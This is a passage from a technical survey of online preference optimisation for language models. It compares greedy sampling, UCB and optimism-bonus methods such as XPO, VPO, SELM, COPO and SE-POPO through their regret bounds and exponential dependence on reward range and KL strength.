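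$$C \cdot \log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta) \cdot \log T \cdot \eta e^{2\eta}.$$

By comparison, regret in bandit problems without the penalty grows at least as fast as √T in the worst case.

The original proof took a different route through the last two steps. Wu and colleagues asked how often a new pair could still surprise a learner that had fitted all the earlier ones. For a new pair, they took the largest disagreement between two candidate reward functions about its reward gap, relative to their disagreement on past pairs:

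$$U_t = \sup_{R_1,R_2} \frac{|\Delta_1(t) - \Delta_2(t)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{i<t}\big(\Delta_1(i)-\Delta_2(i)\big)^2}}.$$

Here $\Delta_j(i)$ is the gap that candidate $R_j$ assigns to the pair in round i, and λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension, d, is the largest sum of min(1, U²) over any sequence of T pairs. The paper's main theorem gives the regret as order $e^{\eta}\,d\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta)$, but the appendix derives a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$ instead of $e^{\eta}$.

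For rich function classes, d can be very large. Wang and colleagues replace it with log T. They notice that each earlier policy covers the new one, so they can average over all earlier rounds without tracking which pairs were surprising.

Both papers draw the second answer from the reference policy, whereas Guo and colleagues draw both answers from the current model. The same proof extends to that case, but with $e^{3\eta}$ in place of $e^{2\eta}$, because the reference policy's probability of an answer is at most $e^{\eta}$ times any greedy policy's.

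A companion theorem makes it doubtful that the current model deserves the credit. Wu and colleagues also analyse a greedy learner that trains once on a fixed dataset. If both answers in every pair come from the reference policy, it gets within ε of the best policy after

$$\frac{6\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 8 trillion at η = 10. The online bound has the same dependence on η and, apart from logarithms, also gives a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that resampling from the current model beats one large batch from the starting model. It supports a narrower claim, which is that a varied starting model and a strong penalty make the choice of sampler much less important.

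### When a confidence bound does better

Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with upper-confidence-bound (UCB) exploration, which favours answers whose rewards are still uncertain. Their UCB method for preferences takes the first answer from the greedy policy and chooses the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's regret is at most the smaller of ηd and √(dT).

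The UCB bound doesn't grow exponentially with η, but it depends on d. The greedy bound is smaller roughly when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is less than d. Over 10,000 rounds, η must be below 2.3 if d is 1,000, and below 5.8 if d is a million. At η = 10, which corresponds to the β = 0.1 that Dong and colleagues used, d would have to exceed about 4.5 billion. Nobody knows d for a large language model, and comparing upper bounds doesn't show which method performs better.

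Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, in which the learner saw numerical rewards instead of preferences. The researchers varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 across runs of 5,000 rounds each. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than UCB at small and moderate η. At large η, greedy sampling could get stuck on inferior answers, and UCB did better.

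Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six answers and preference labels. At η = 1, greedy sampling and two strengths of optimism bonus had similar regret curves, though greedy sampling did slightly worse as the rounds went on. They also ran greedy sampling alone at η = 2 and η = 3, and it still converged.

These experiments support the theory in a setting where it is already favourable, but they hardly test it with a near-certain judge. Wu and colleagues drew prompts, answers and reward parameters uniformly at random, which implies a typical reward gap of about 1. At that gap, a judge picks the better answer only about 73% of the time.

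### What happens when rewards span R

Neither paper gives a bound for rewards between 0 and R, but it follows from the same steps. The range enters in two places.

The first is the likelihood ratio. The factor $e^{\eta \hat R}$ can now reach $e^{\eta R}$, so two policies can differ by $e^{2\eta R}$ on the same answer. The second is the slope of the sigmoid, because the proof works with squared errors and so divides by the square of the smallest slope. With rewards between 0 and 1, this costs a factor of at most about 26. With a range of R, it costs about $e^{2R}$ when R is large. The regret bound becomes roughly

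$$\eta\, e^{2\eta R}\, e^{2R}\, \log T\, \log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}T}{\delta}.$$

| R | β = 1/η | Likelihood-ratio factor | Slope factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 22,000 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.4 | 490 million |
| 10 | 1 | 490 million | 490 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 490 million |

A learner's shortfall can't exceed 2R a round, so a regret bound is informative only once it falls below 2RT. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, that takes about half a million comparisons when R = 1 and β = 1, and about 5 × 10²⁰ when R = 10 and β = 1. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so these figures don't predict how long training would take. Still, the theorem gives no useful guarantee in practice once the judge is nearly certain.

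A stronger penalty removes only one of the two exponential factors. At R = 10 and β = 10, the policies stay close together, but the labels are still nearly uninformative about large gaps. The resulting slope factor of $e^{2R}$ is probably larger than necessary, because near-certain labels also contain very little noise. A proof that used this could reduce the factor to about $e^{R}$. Li and Yan's lower bound for methods that always take the second answer from the starting model suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable for this sampler. UCB exploration avoids the likelihood-ratio factor but keeps the slope factor, because its proof uses the same conversion from preferences to rewards.

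In practice, models can move far outside the comfortable range. Dong and colleagues cite an average probability ratio of e²⁵. A policy of the form in the theorem can reach that ratio only if ηR is at least 25, which makes the likelihood-ratio factor at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can fail for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. This is consistent with the greedy theorems, because their regret bounds contain $e^{2\eta}$ or $e^{3\eta}$, where η = 1/β. The bounds grow logarithmically over time, but the constant multiplying the logarithm can be large enough to allow a very long initial failure.

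Both papers also prove bounds that don't depend on R. These use a general preference model, which assigns a win probability to each pair of answers without assuming a hidden reward, and measure regret in penalised win rate against the toughest opponent. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order $\eta e^{3\eta}\log T\log(N_{\mathcal P}T/\delta)$, where $N_{\mathcal P}$ is the number of candidate preference functions. In the original analysis, the factor in η was as large as $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$. Win probabilities never exceed 1, so a more certain judge doesn't enlarge the bound. But a bounded objective also needs a larger η to move the policy the same distance, which is a drawback when good answers are rare because the bound grows exponentially with η.

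### Common and rare correct answers

In the task where right answers earn reward R and wrong answers earn 0, suppose the starting model's pass rate is p. Then the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a right answer by $e^{\eta R}$. For the best policy to be right 99% of the time, $e^{\eta R}$ must equal 99(1 − p)/p. The theorem's likelihood-ratio factor is the square of that number.

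| Starting pass rate | Odds multiplier for 99% accuracy | Likelihood-ratio factor | Average pairs until one is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 396 | 160,000 | 3 |
| 2% | 4,900 | 24 million | 26 |
| 0.01% | 990,000 | 980 billion | 5,000 |

The last column assumes that both answers come from the starting model. At a pass rate of 20%, passive exploration works. About one pair in three is mixed, meaning it contains a right and a wrong answer. A nearly certain judge identifies the right one, and the next model writes it more often. The theorem is far too pessimistic here because its constants cover every possible reward function, including those with many levels of quality. The strongest argument for passive exploration on checkable questions is therefore based on counting mixed pairs, and it depends much more on the pass rate than on β.

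When the probability of a right answer is 0.01%, the count is also discouraging, and the general preference model does not help. A right answer's expected win rate exceeds a wrong answer's by only one half, whatever mixture of right and wrong answers the opponent gives, so the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of only $e^{\eta/2}$. Raising the probability to 99% would require η of about 28, which makes $e^{3\eta}$ about 10³⁶.

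A strong penalty keeps these constants small but also limits how much the policy can improve. With ηR = 1, the best policy raises a pass rate of 0.01% to only 0.027%. The learner can have very low regret on this prompt while almost never answering it correctly, because the best policy almost never does either. If the starting pass rate is 20%, the best policy under the same penalty reaches about 40%.

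Training on other prompts may help more than this single-prompt calculation suggests. A language model shares its parameters across questions, so learning to solve easier problems could raise its pass rate on a hard one before it has produced a mixed pair for that problem. The theorems allow for shared structure through the class of candidate reward functions, but the worst-case ratio $e^{2\eta R}$ does not reflect it.

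Real DPO training also lacks a guarantee in the proof. Wu and colleagues restrict the learner to bounded reward functions, so no answer's probability can fall below $e^{-\eta}$ times its starting value. The DPO loss doesn't bound rewards, so if a correct solution loses an early comparison to a tidier correct one, its probability can fall well below that floor. The model may then take a long time to sample it again.

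## The view that uncertain answers need an optimism bonus on reward

Passive exploration is weakest when the starting model almost never writes the best answer. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism under uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable view of the world that still fits the data. Xie and colleagues explain that acting on this view earns high reward if it is correct and otherwise produces the data needed to correct it.

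In a small problem, a learner can compute a confidence interval for each answer's reward and choose the answer with the highest upper bound. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, argue that such intervals are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks, let alone language models. Their method, VPO, instead adds a term to the training loss. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, and SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), also add such a term. The three papers appeared independently in May 2024.

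### Turning optimism into a loss

The three methods share a template. They choose a reward function $r$ that fits the comparisons and would also allow some policy to score highly:

$$\min_r\; \big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D) - \alpha\, J^\star(r)\big\}, \qquad J^\star(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

Here $\ell$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs $\mathcal D$, and $J^\star(r)$ is the maximum achievable value of reward minus KL penalty if $r$ were the true reward. The coefficient α sets the strength of the bonus.

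Suppose the labelled pairs for the divisor question so far contain only B and C. Two reward functions both rank B above C, but one gives the untested answer A a low reward and the other a high one. Both fit the comparisons equally well, so the bonus favours the second. The next model writes A more often, and the judge's labels then show whether A deserves the high reward.

Under this template, adding 100 to every reward leaves $\ell$ unchanged but raises $J^\star$ by 100. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring rewards to average zero over the answers of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal.

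This requirement also makes the bonus easy to compute. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$, the closed-form solution behind DPO gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every answer to a prompt, and its average over prompts is $J^\star(r)$. The left-hand side therefore has the same average whichever policy supplies the answers. Averaging over π_cal, whose mean reward is zero, leaves

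$$J^\star(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Raising the best achievable score is thus the same as lowering the log-probability of answers from π_cal. If ordinary answers have an average reward of zero, the best policy can make them unlikely only when some other answer has a much higher reward.

### XPO's one-line change to DPO

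In each round, XPO samples one answer from the current model and one, $\tilde y$, from the starting model. The judge labels the pair, and the next policy minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\; -\sum_{(y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D_t}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

The first sum is the one-line change, and it lowers the probability of the comparator's answers. The second is the ordinary DPO loss. With α = 0, the method differs from online DPO only in taking the second answer from the starting model.

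Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a rare one with reward 1 and a common one with reward 0, and the starting model writes the rare one with probability $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. At β = 0.05, this is about 1 in 22,000. The best policy multiplies the odds of the rare answer by $e^{20}$, so it writes that answer almost every time. Online DPO needs about 11,000 pairs on average before the rare answer first appears. Until then, both answers in every pair are identical, so the labels provide no training signal. At β = 0.02, the average rises to about 36 billion pairs.

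XPO gets unstuck after one round. The first pair almost certainly contains the common answer twice, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy, and the bonus lowers the common answer's probability as far as the policy class allows. The next model can then write the rare answer often, and the judge prefers it to the comparator's common answer 73% of the time. If the rare answer were worse, it would lose most comparisons, and the DPO loss would soon outweigh a small bonus.

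Xie and colleagues prove a formal result with weaker constants than this example. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a two-answer problem in which, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best score for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The result also holds for iterative and offline DPO.

### DPO as an estimate of future value

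Xie and colleagues explain the method by treating an answer as a sequence of decisions, one per token. Let $Q^\star$ be the value of writing a given token after a given prefix, assuming that the model continues in the best possible way. This value includes future reward and the KL penalty. Let $V^\star(x)$ be the best value available at the prompt. For every complete answer, the best policy satisfies

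$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - V^\star(x).$$

Other policies satisfy the same kind of equation with an added error for each token, called a Bellman error. This is the difference between the policy's implied value for the token and the sum of the token's reward and the implied value of the longer prefix. The errors add up over the answer, while the intermediate values cancel.

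Two answers to the same prompt share the same value at the prompt, so that value cancels in the DPO loss. Fitting preferences therefore reduces the accumulated Bellman errors and makes the policy an implicit estimate of $Q^\star$. This works for each individual answer because adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. Xie and colleagues don't expect the DPO objective to suit tasks in which the same action can lead to different states.

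The equation also provides the first step of their proof. The shortfall of a policy π against the best policy splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb E_{\tilde y}\big[\log\pi(\tilde y)-\log\pi^\star(\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{too little optimism}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e_\pi(y)] - \mathbb E_{\tilde y}[e_\pi(\tilde y)]}_{\text{reward error}}, \qquad e_\pi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-r(y).$$

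The expectations over $\tilde y$ use the comparator's answers, and the bonus controls the first part by lowering log π on those answers. The second part involves errors on the new policy's answers, but the data come from earlier policies. The DPO loss keeps errors on the earlier data small, and coverage connects these to errors on the new policy's answers by limiting how often a new policy can concentrate on answers that earlier policies rarely produced.

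### The guarantee and its exponential factor

Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies that training can produce, and assume that the best policy is among them. Let $V_{\max}/\beta$ be the largest absolute value of log(π/π_ref). With a suitable α, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

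The coverability coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2 in the two-answer example, however rarely the starting model writes the better answer. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound for greedy sampling contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.05. XPO removes this factor, but its shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt T$, compared with roughly 1/T for greedy sampling.

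The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ remains, and solving for T squares it, so the number of comparisons grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$. This factor is about 55 for a reward range of 1, about 490 million for a range of 5, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for a range of 10.

In a footnote, Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range, R_max, "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and add that it "can be found in all prior sample complexity guarantees for this framework". The prior guarantees don't establish that the dependence is intrinsic, because their proofs could all share the same wasteful step. The paper's own impossibility result concerns 1/β, not R_max.

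Chen and colleagues later credited Xie and colleagues with raising the open problem of whether an online method can have a sample complexity polynomial in R_max. The discussion of future work in the 2024 XPO preprint does not list this question, but it does propose extending XPO to general preference models.

### How VPO and SELM differ

VPO has the same two-part loss, but its bonus lowers the probability of answers drawn from π_cal, and these answers need not appear in any comparison. VPO samples both answers in each pair from the current model. Xie and colleagues warn against this sampling rule for XPO, saying it can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when the starting model has good coverage.

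The VPO guarantee has a related weakness. It assumes that reward is a linear function of $d$ known features whose parameter vector has length at most C. The reward regret, measured after subtracting the KL penalty, is then at most of order

$$e^{2C + C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T},$$

ignoring logarithms, where κ is the largest ratio π_cal/π_ref. At C = 1, the exponential factor is about 20 when β = 1 and about 160,000 when β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues point to this dependence on β as an important difference from XPO, whose bound avoids it. One plausible source is that the data come from the current model while the bonus is centred on π_cal, so the proof must relate two policies that can drift far apart.

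Cen and colleagues also offer a version for fixed datasets, which reverses the sign of the bonus. It raises the probability of answers from π_cal, which discourages the model from relying on high rewards that can't be checked against the data. If the answers from π_cal are the dataset's preferred answers, this resembles the supervised term that other methods add to limit likelihood displacement.

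SELM starts from a simpler bonus, α max r(x,y), which is α times the highest reward any answer could have. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the average advantage in reward over the reference policy, minus the KL penalty. Because the new bonus uses a difference between two rewards, adding a constant to every reward no longer increases it. The resulting loss is the same as VPO's with π_cal set to the reference policy.

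In practice, SELM replaces the reference policy after every round with the model it has just trained. It splits a preference dataset into three parts and uses one per round. For each prompt, the current model writes one new answer, a small ranking model compares it with the two answers already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair.

Zhang and colleagues say that the algorithm in their proof differs from this practical version and is closer to XPO. They credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues. Their regret bound is

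$$\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{PGEC}}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,T\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{PGEC}}$ measures the complexity of the learning problem. Here R_max has a different meaning from its usual one: it bounds the absolute value of log(π/π_ref). If hidden rewards span R, the best policy can have a log-ratio as large as R/β. The exponent can therefore contain 1/β even though β doesn't appear in the formula.

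### A bonus for rarely seen answers

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, object that these bonuses rely mostly on the model's own probabilities. The reward of an improbable answer isn't necessarily uncertain. Their method, COPO, tries to measure uncertainty by how many times an answer has appeared in the data.

They begin with a linear reward and a confidence set around its fitted parameters. Choosing the most favourable parameters in the set adds a bonus that grows when past comparisons cover the policy's answers poorly. If each answer has its own independent feature, the bonus becomes a count, and the training objective is

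$$-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the answer has appeared and λ is a positive constant. Ignoring λ, an answer seen once has a bonus of 1, while one seen 100 times has a bonus of 0.1.

To get from the confidence set to a count, the paper's lemma equates the confidence term with the average of $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$. Even if the data matrix contains only counts, the two are equal only in special cases, such as a single prompt to which the policy always gives the same answer. If a policy splits its probability equally between two equally rare answers, the confidence term is about 71% of the average. The original term also depends on which answers were compared with each other, which a count does not include.

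That omission matters when preferences are nearly certain. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, if the good and best answers have each been compared with the poor answer 1,000 times, both their bonuses have fallen to about 0.03, but the learner probably still has no evidence about which of the two is better.

Long answers rarely recur word for word, so an exact count would nearly always be zero. Bai and colleagues therefore estimate counts with a small "coin-flipping" network. Each time an answer appears, they draw a random vector whose entries are +1 or −1 and train the network to predict it from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. The best prediction for an answer seen m times is the average of its m vectors. Each entry of that average has an expected square of 1/m, so they can estimate the count from the size of the network's output.

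Answers with similar representations share counts. In mathematics, a correct solution that differs from a familiar wrong one by a single digit could therefore look familiar too, while a reworded wrong solution could look new.

The count bonus also acts through answers the model samples, so if the model writes a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, that answer's own bonus will seldom contribute to a training step. XPO lowers the probability of familiar answers, which can free probability for an unseen one, but it does not direct that probability to any particular alternative.

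### The step from preferences to rewards

In all four analyses, the learner observes preferences but the regret depends on rewards. Bai and colleagues show the conversion most openly. Their bound on parameter error includes the factor

$$\frac1\gamma = e^{B}+2+e^{-B},$$

where B limits the length of the reward parameter vector. This is one over the slope of the sigmoid at a gap of B, the source of the exponential cost already described for near-certain preferences. The factor then passes into their $\sqrt T$ regret bound. Their assumptions actually allow reward gaps as large as 2B, so using the slope at B looks too favourable.

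Near the end of its proof, XPO converts between the logarithmic loss on preferences, which training minimises, and the squared errors in reward gaps, on which the shortfall depends. XPO describes this step as standard in its proof sketch, and the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ appears in the final theorem.

| Method | Comparator in the theory | Exponential factor in the bound | What the exponent limits |
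|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Usually the starting model | $e^{2R_{\max}}$ | Hidden reward range |
| VPO | Current model | $e^{2C+C/\beta}$ | Length of the reward parameters |
| SELM | Similar to XPO | $e^{R_{\max}}$ | Largest absolute log(π/π_ref) |
| COPO | Left open | $e^{B}+2+e^{-B}$ | Length of the reward parameters |

The factors use different scales and multiply different measures of complexity, so a smaller factor doesn't mean a better method. But all four bounds have a similar structure. Coverability or the number of features reflects how much the learner must explore, which optimism helps with, and the exponential reflects how little a label may reveal about reward.

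Flat slopes also make the strength of the bonus hard to choose. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the learner believes one is better by 4. This error raises the expected loss by about 1.3 per comparison. If the true gap is 8 and the learner believes it is 12, the error is the same size but raises the expected loss by only about 0.001. A bonus that is harmless for close comparisons can therefore create large false gaps where the judge is nearly certain.

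The XPO theorem compensates by making α proportional to $e^{-2R_{\max}}$. At a reward range of 10, that factor is about two billionths. This setting secures the guarantee, but it almost turns the bonus off in the regime where good exploration would save the most labels.

### Better exploration against the same opponent

Optimism can lead the model to write a new answer, but it can't make a lopsided comparison more informative. In the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, XPO could lead the model to write both the good answer and the best one, but each would still be compared with the starting model's poor answer. This would make it no easier to tell which of the two is better. Li and Yan's lower bound concerns this choice of comparator.

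In another version of XPO, also from Xie and colleagues, the second answer comes from a random earlier policy instead of the starting model. Once those policies include some that write the good answer, the best answer will sometimes be compared with an answer only 2 below it. VPO can produce such pairs too, because both of its answers come from the current model. These choices should help in practice, but the proofs still allow for the largest possible gap and keep an exponential factor. Chen and colleagues change the bonus as well, rewarding a high win rate against the comparator instead of a high reward.

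If every answer is either right or wrong, a poor comparator matters much less, and the main difficulty is finding a right answer at all. An optimism bonus is most useful in this setting. Xie and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, arguing that a model is unlikely to produce new and correct proofs by chance.

How much an optimism bonus helps depends on the number of possible answers. An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a model that wrote only final answers would have a coverability of at most 1,000. If that model gave the right answer only once in 10,000 attempts, learning to avoid each failed answer could beat random sampling. A model that writes out its reasoning has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, the general upper limit on coverability is about 10⁴⁷⁰. The real value may be far smaller, because a model's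 parameters link the probabilities of related texts, but nobody has measured it for this kind of task.

The bonus can also make correct answers less likely. If the starting model solves a question 90% of the time, about nine in ten of the comparator's answers are correct, and XPO lowers the log-probability of each of them. DPO already tends to make preferred answers less likely, and the bonus could add to this effect. The DPO loss should counteract the bonus when a correct answer is paired with a wrong one, but at that pass rate most pairs contain two correct answers.

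Zhang and colleagues report some evidence against this concern. After one round, SELM gave higher implied rewards than DPO to both the preferred and rejected answers in held-out preference pairs. However, those answers came from a dataset, whereas the exact bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's own answers.

### Does the bonus make answers longer?

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends it. Training can therefore lower a familiar answer's probability by making the model less likely to stop where that answer stops, and the model may then keep writing. A count-based bonus could have a similar effect, since longer texts can differ from earlier ones in more ways. If the judge also favors longer answers, its labels won't correct the drift toward length.

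The SELM results don't show this happening in chat. After three rounds of training from the Zephyr model, answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,694 characters with SELM and 1,717 with iterative DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the averages were 1,948 and 1,930. Across both models and all three rounds, SELM's answers were shorter in four of six comparisons, and the lengths never differed by much more than 3%.

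This is reassuring only for bonuses of the strength used there. Zhang and colleagues found that a very small α behaved much like iterative DPO, while a large one made the model too optimistic to be effective. A test in mathematics would also need a measure other than average length to separate useful extra reasoning from padding.

### From the theorem to a training run

XPO's theory assumes that each update finds the exact minimum of its loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, even for simple log-linear policies, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. They expect optimisation to get harder as β falls. For β above roughly R_max, a suitable loss is convex, but a penalty that strong lets the model move only slightly towards rare answers.

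The exact bonus has zero gradient at the start of training, because the model equals the starting model and the expected log-probability of the starting model's answers is at its maximum. Suppose the starting model writes a rare answer 1% of the time and β is 1. Raising that probability to 50% increases the bonus term $J^\star$ by 0.64, but lowering it to 0.1% also increases it, by 0.014. The global optimum favours the rare answer, but a small step in either direction increases the bonus. The direction of training then depends on the comparisons and on which answers the comparator samples.

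The practical algorithms also explore in far fewer rounds. The XPO experiment used three large rounds, so an optimistic model supplied new answers only in the second and third. Xie and colleagues say their guarantees still hold with larger batches and fewer updates, but three rounds leave little chance to reject one promising answer and try another.

SELM and COPO depart further from what their proofs assume. Both reset the reference policy each round, so the KL penalty limits each step but doesn't keep the model close to where it started. Both also take one new answer and two old ones, then train on the best and worst of the three. This tends to widen the reward gap between the paired answers, which makes the preference label easier to predict and less informative about reward.

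Supporters can reasonably reply that a training method doesn't need to satisfy every assumption of its proof to be useful. The bonus requires little extra computation, and setting α to zero recovers ordinary iterative DPO or something close to it. But a better score from one of these simplified methods would not confirm the bound, because the reset reference policy, the selected pairs and the small number of rounds could also affect how the method explores.

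## The view that answers should be tested against an improving comparator

Chen and colleagues change both the exploration bonus and the comparator to make comparisons more informative. Their algorithm, SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimisation), has an inner routine, POPO, that learns to beat a fixed comparator. The outer loop then makes POPO's output the new comparator and runs POPO again.

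### A bonus on win rate

XPO and its relatives favour reward functions under which some policy would earn a high reward. POPO favours reward functions under which its own policy would often win. For a candidate reward $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the best policy after the KL penalty and $P_r$ the Bradley-Terry win probability. POPO then solves

$$\max_r\; \big\{-\ell(r,\mathcal D) + \alpha\, G(r)\big\}, \qquad G(r) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_r,\; y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[P_r(y \succ y')\big].$$

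The two kinds of bonus differ most for answers that already look much better than the comparator's. Suppose an untested answer could be either 5 or 10 reward units better than the comparator's. Assuming 10 instead of 5 increases a bonus on reward by as much as 5, but increases a bonus on win rate by only 0.007. POPO therefore has little incentive to assign enormous rewards to untested answers.

Substituting the implied reward from DPO leaves an objective in the policy alone:

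$$\max_\pi\; \sum_{s}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_s)}\Big) + \alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\Big)\Big].$$

The sum is the ordinary DPO objective, and the expectation is the policy's own estimate of its win rate against the comparator. One run of POPO works like this:

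1. Draw a prompt, then sample one answer from the current policy and one from the comparator.
2. Ask the judge which is better and add the labelled pair to the run's data.
3. Fit the next policy to all the run's pairs with the objective above.
4. After T rounds, return one of the run's policies, chosen at random.

SE-POPO wraps this routine in a second loop:

1. Use the starting model as the first comparator.
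2. Run POPO, with the learner also beginning at the starting model.
3. Make the returned policy the next comparator.
4. Repeat until POPO has run R_max times (rounded up), and return the last run's policy.

The comparator stays fixed within a run, so it lags behind the policy being trained. The bonus needs some lag to work. If the comparator were always the same as the policy being trained, every policy would win half the time and the bonus would be constant.

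A developer who already has a strong comparator doesn't need the outer loop. Chen and colleagues give the example of training against GPT-4o, where POPO alone would approach the best policy's win rate against that model.

### The version without fresh samples

Estimating the expectation in the bonus requires sampling new answers from the policy being trained at every gradient step. These answers need no labels, but Chen and colleagues found generating them extremely slow. They also tried reweighting answers already sampled from the comparator, but this performed very poorly. They attribute this to the weights being unstable when the two policies differ greatly.

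They settled on dropping the fresh answer from the formula:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\Big)\Big].$$

Like XPO's bonus, this one lowers the probability of the comparator's answers, but its sigmoid weakens the push as an answer's implied reward falls. XPO's bonus pushes each answer's log-probability down with constant force α. Here the force is αβ times the slope of the sigmoid, so it starts at αβ/4 and drops below 3% of that once the answer's implied reward has fallen by 5.

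A lemma bounds the cost of the simplification. At the optimum for any candidate reward, the two bonuses differ by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r^{\star}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_r^\star$ is the policy with the highest reward under $r$, ignoring the penalty. If the starting model writes the best answer once in 10,000 attempts, this KL divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2. At β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the lemma allows an error of 0.46 in a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. The simplification is safe in the theorem because β there shrinks faster than 1/√T. For 60,000 comparisons, that means a value well below 0.004.

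Dropping the fresh answer may also affect answer length. Chen and colleagues report that XPO and SE-POPO both wrote slightly longer answers than DPO, and they attribute this to the pressure to make existing answers less likely. They expect the full objective to counteract that pressure, but they did not train with it.

### Why POPO's win rate approaches the best possible

The proof first bounds preference regret against the fixed comparator. It splits each round's shortfall into three parts.

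One part is insufficient optimism, the amount by which the policy's estimated win rate falls below the true win rate of the best KL-penalised policy. POPO chooses the reward function that maximises fit plus bonus, so the estimated win rate can be lower only if the fit is better. This part is small because the true reward function fits nearly as well as any candidate. It is smaller still when the chosen reward function predicts past pairs badly, because its fit is then worse.

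Another part is overconfidence, the amount by which the policy overestimates its own win rate. Chen and colleagues assume that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, so predictions can be wrong in only a limited number of new directions before past data constrain them. A large total overestimate would require large errors on past pairs, and the first part already accounts for those errors.

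The last part comes from the KL penalty, which keeps even an ideal learner away from the best unpenalised policy. This part is at most $\beta C_{\mathrm{KL}}/4$ per round, where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the best unpenalised policy to the starting model.

Adding the parts gives, up to a constant,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\pi_{\mathrm{sam}},T) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{dT\log\frac{T}{d}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|}{\delta}} + \beta T C_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

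where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Every error here is an error in win probability, so the proof never has to divide by the slope of the sigmoid.

The preprint contains a slip in the weight of the bonus. It sets α proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(T/d)}{T\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}},$$

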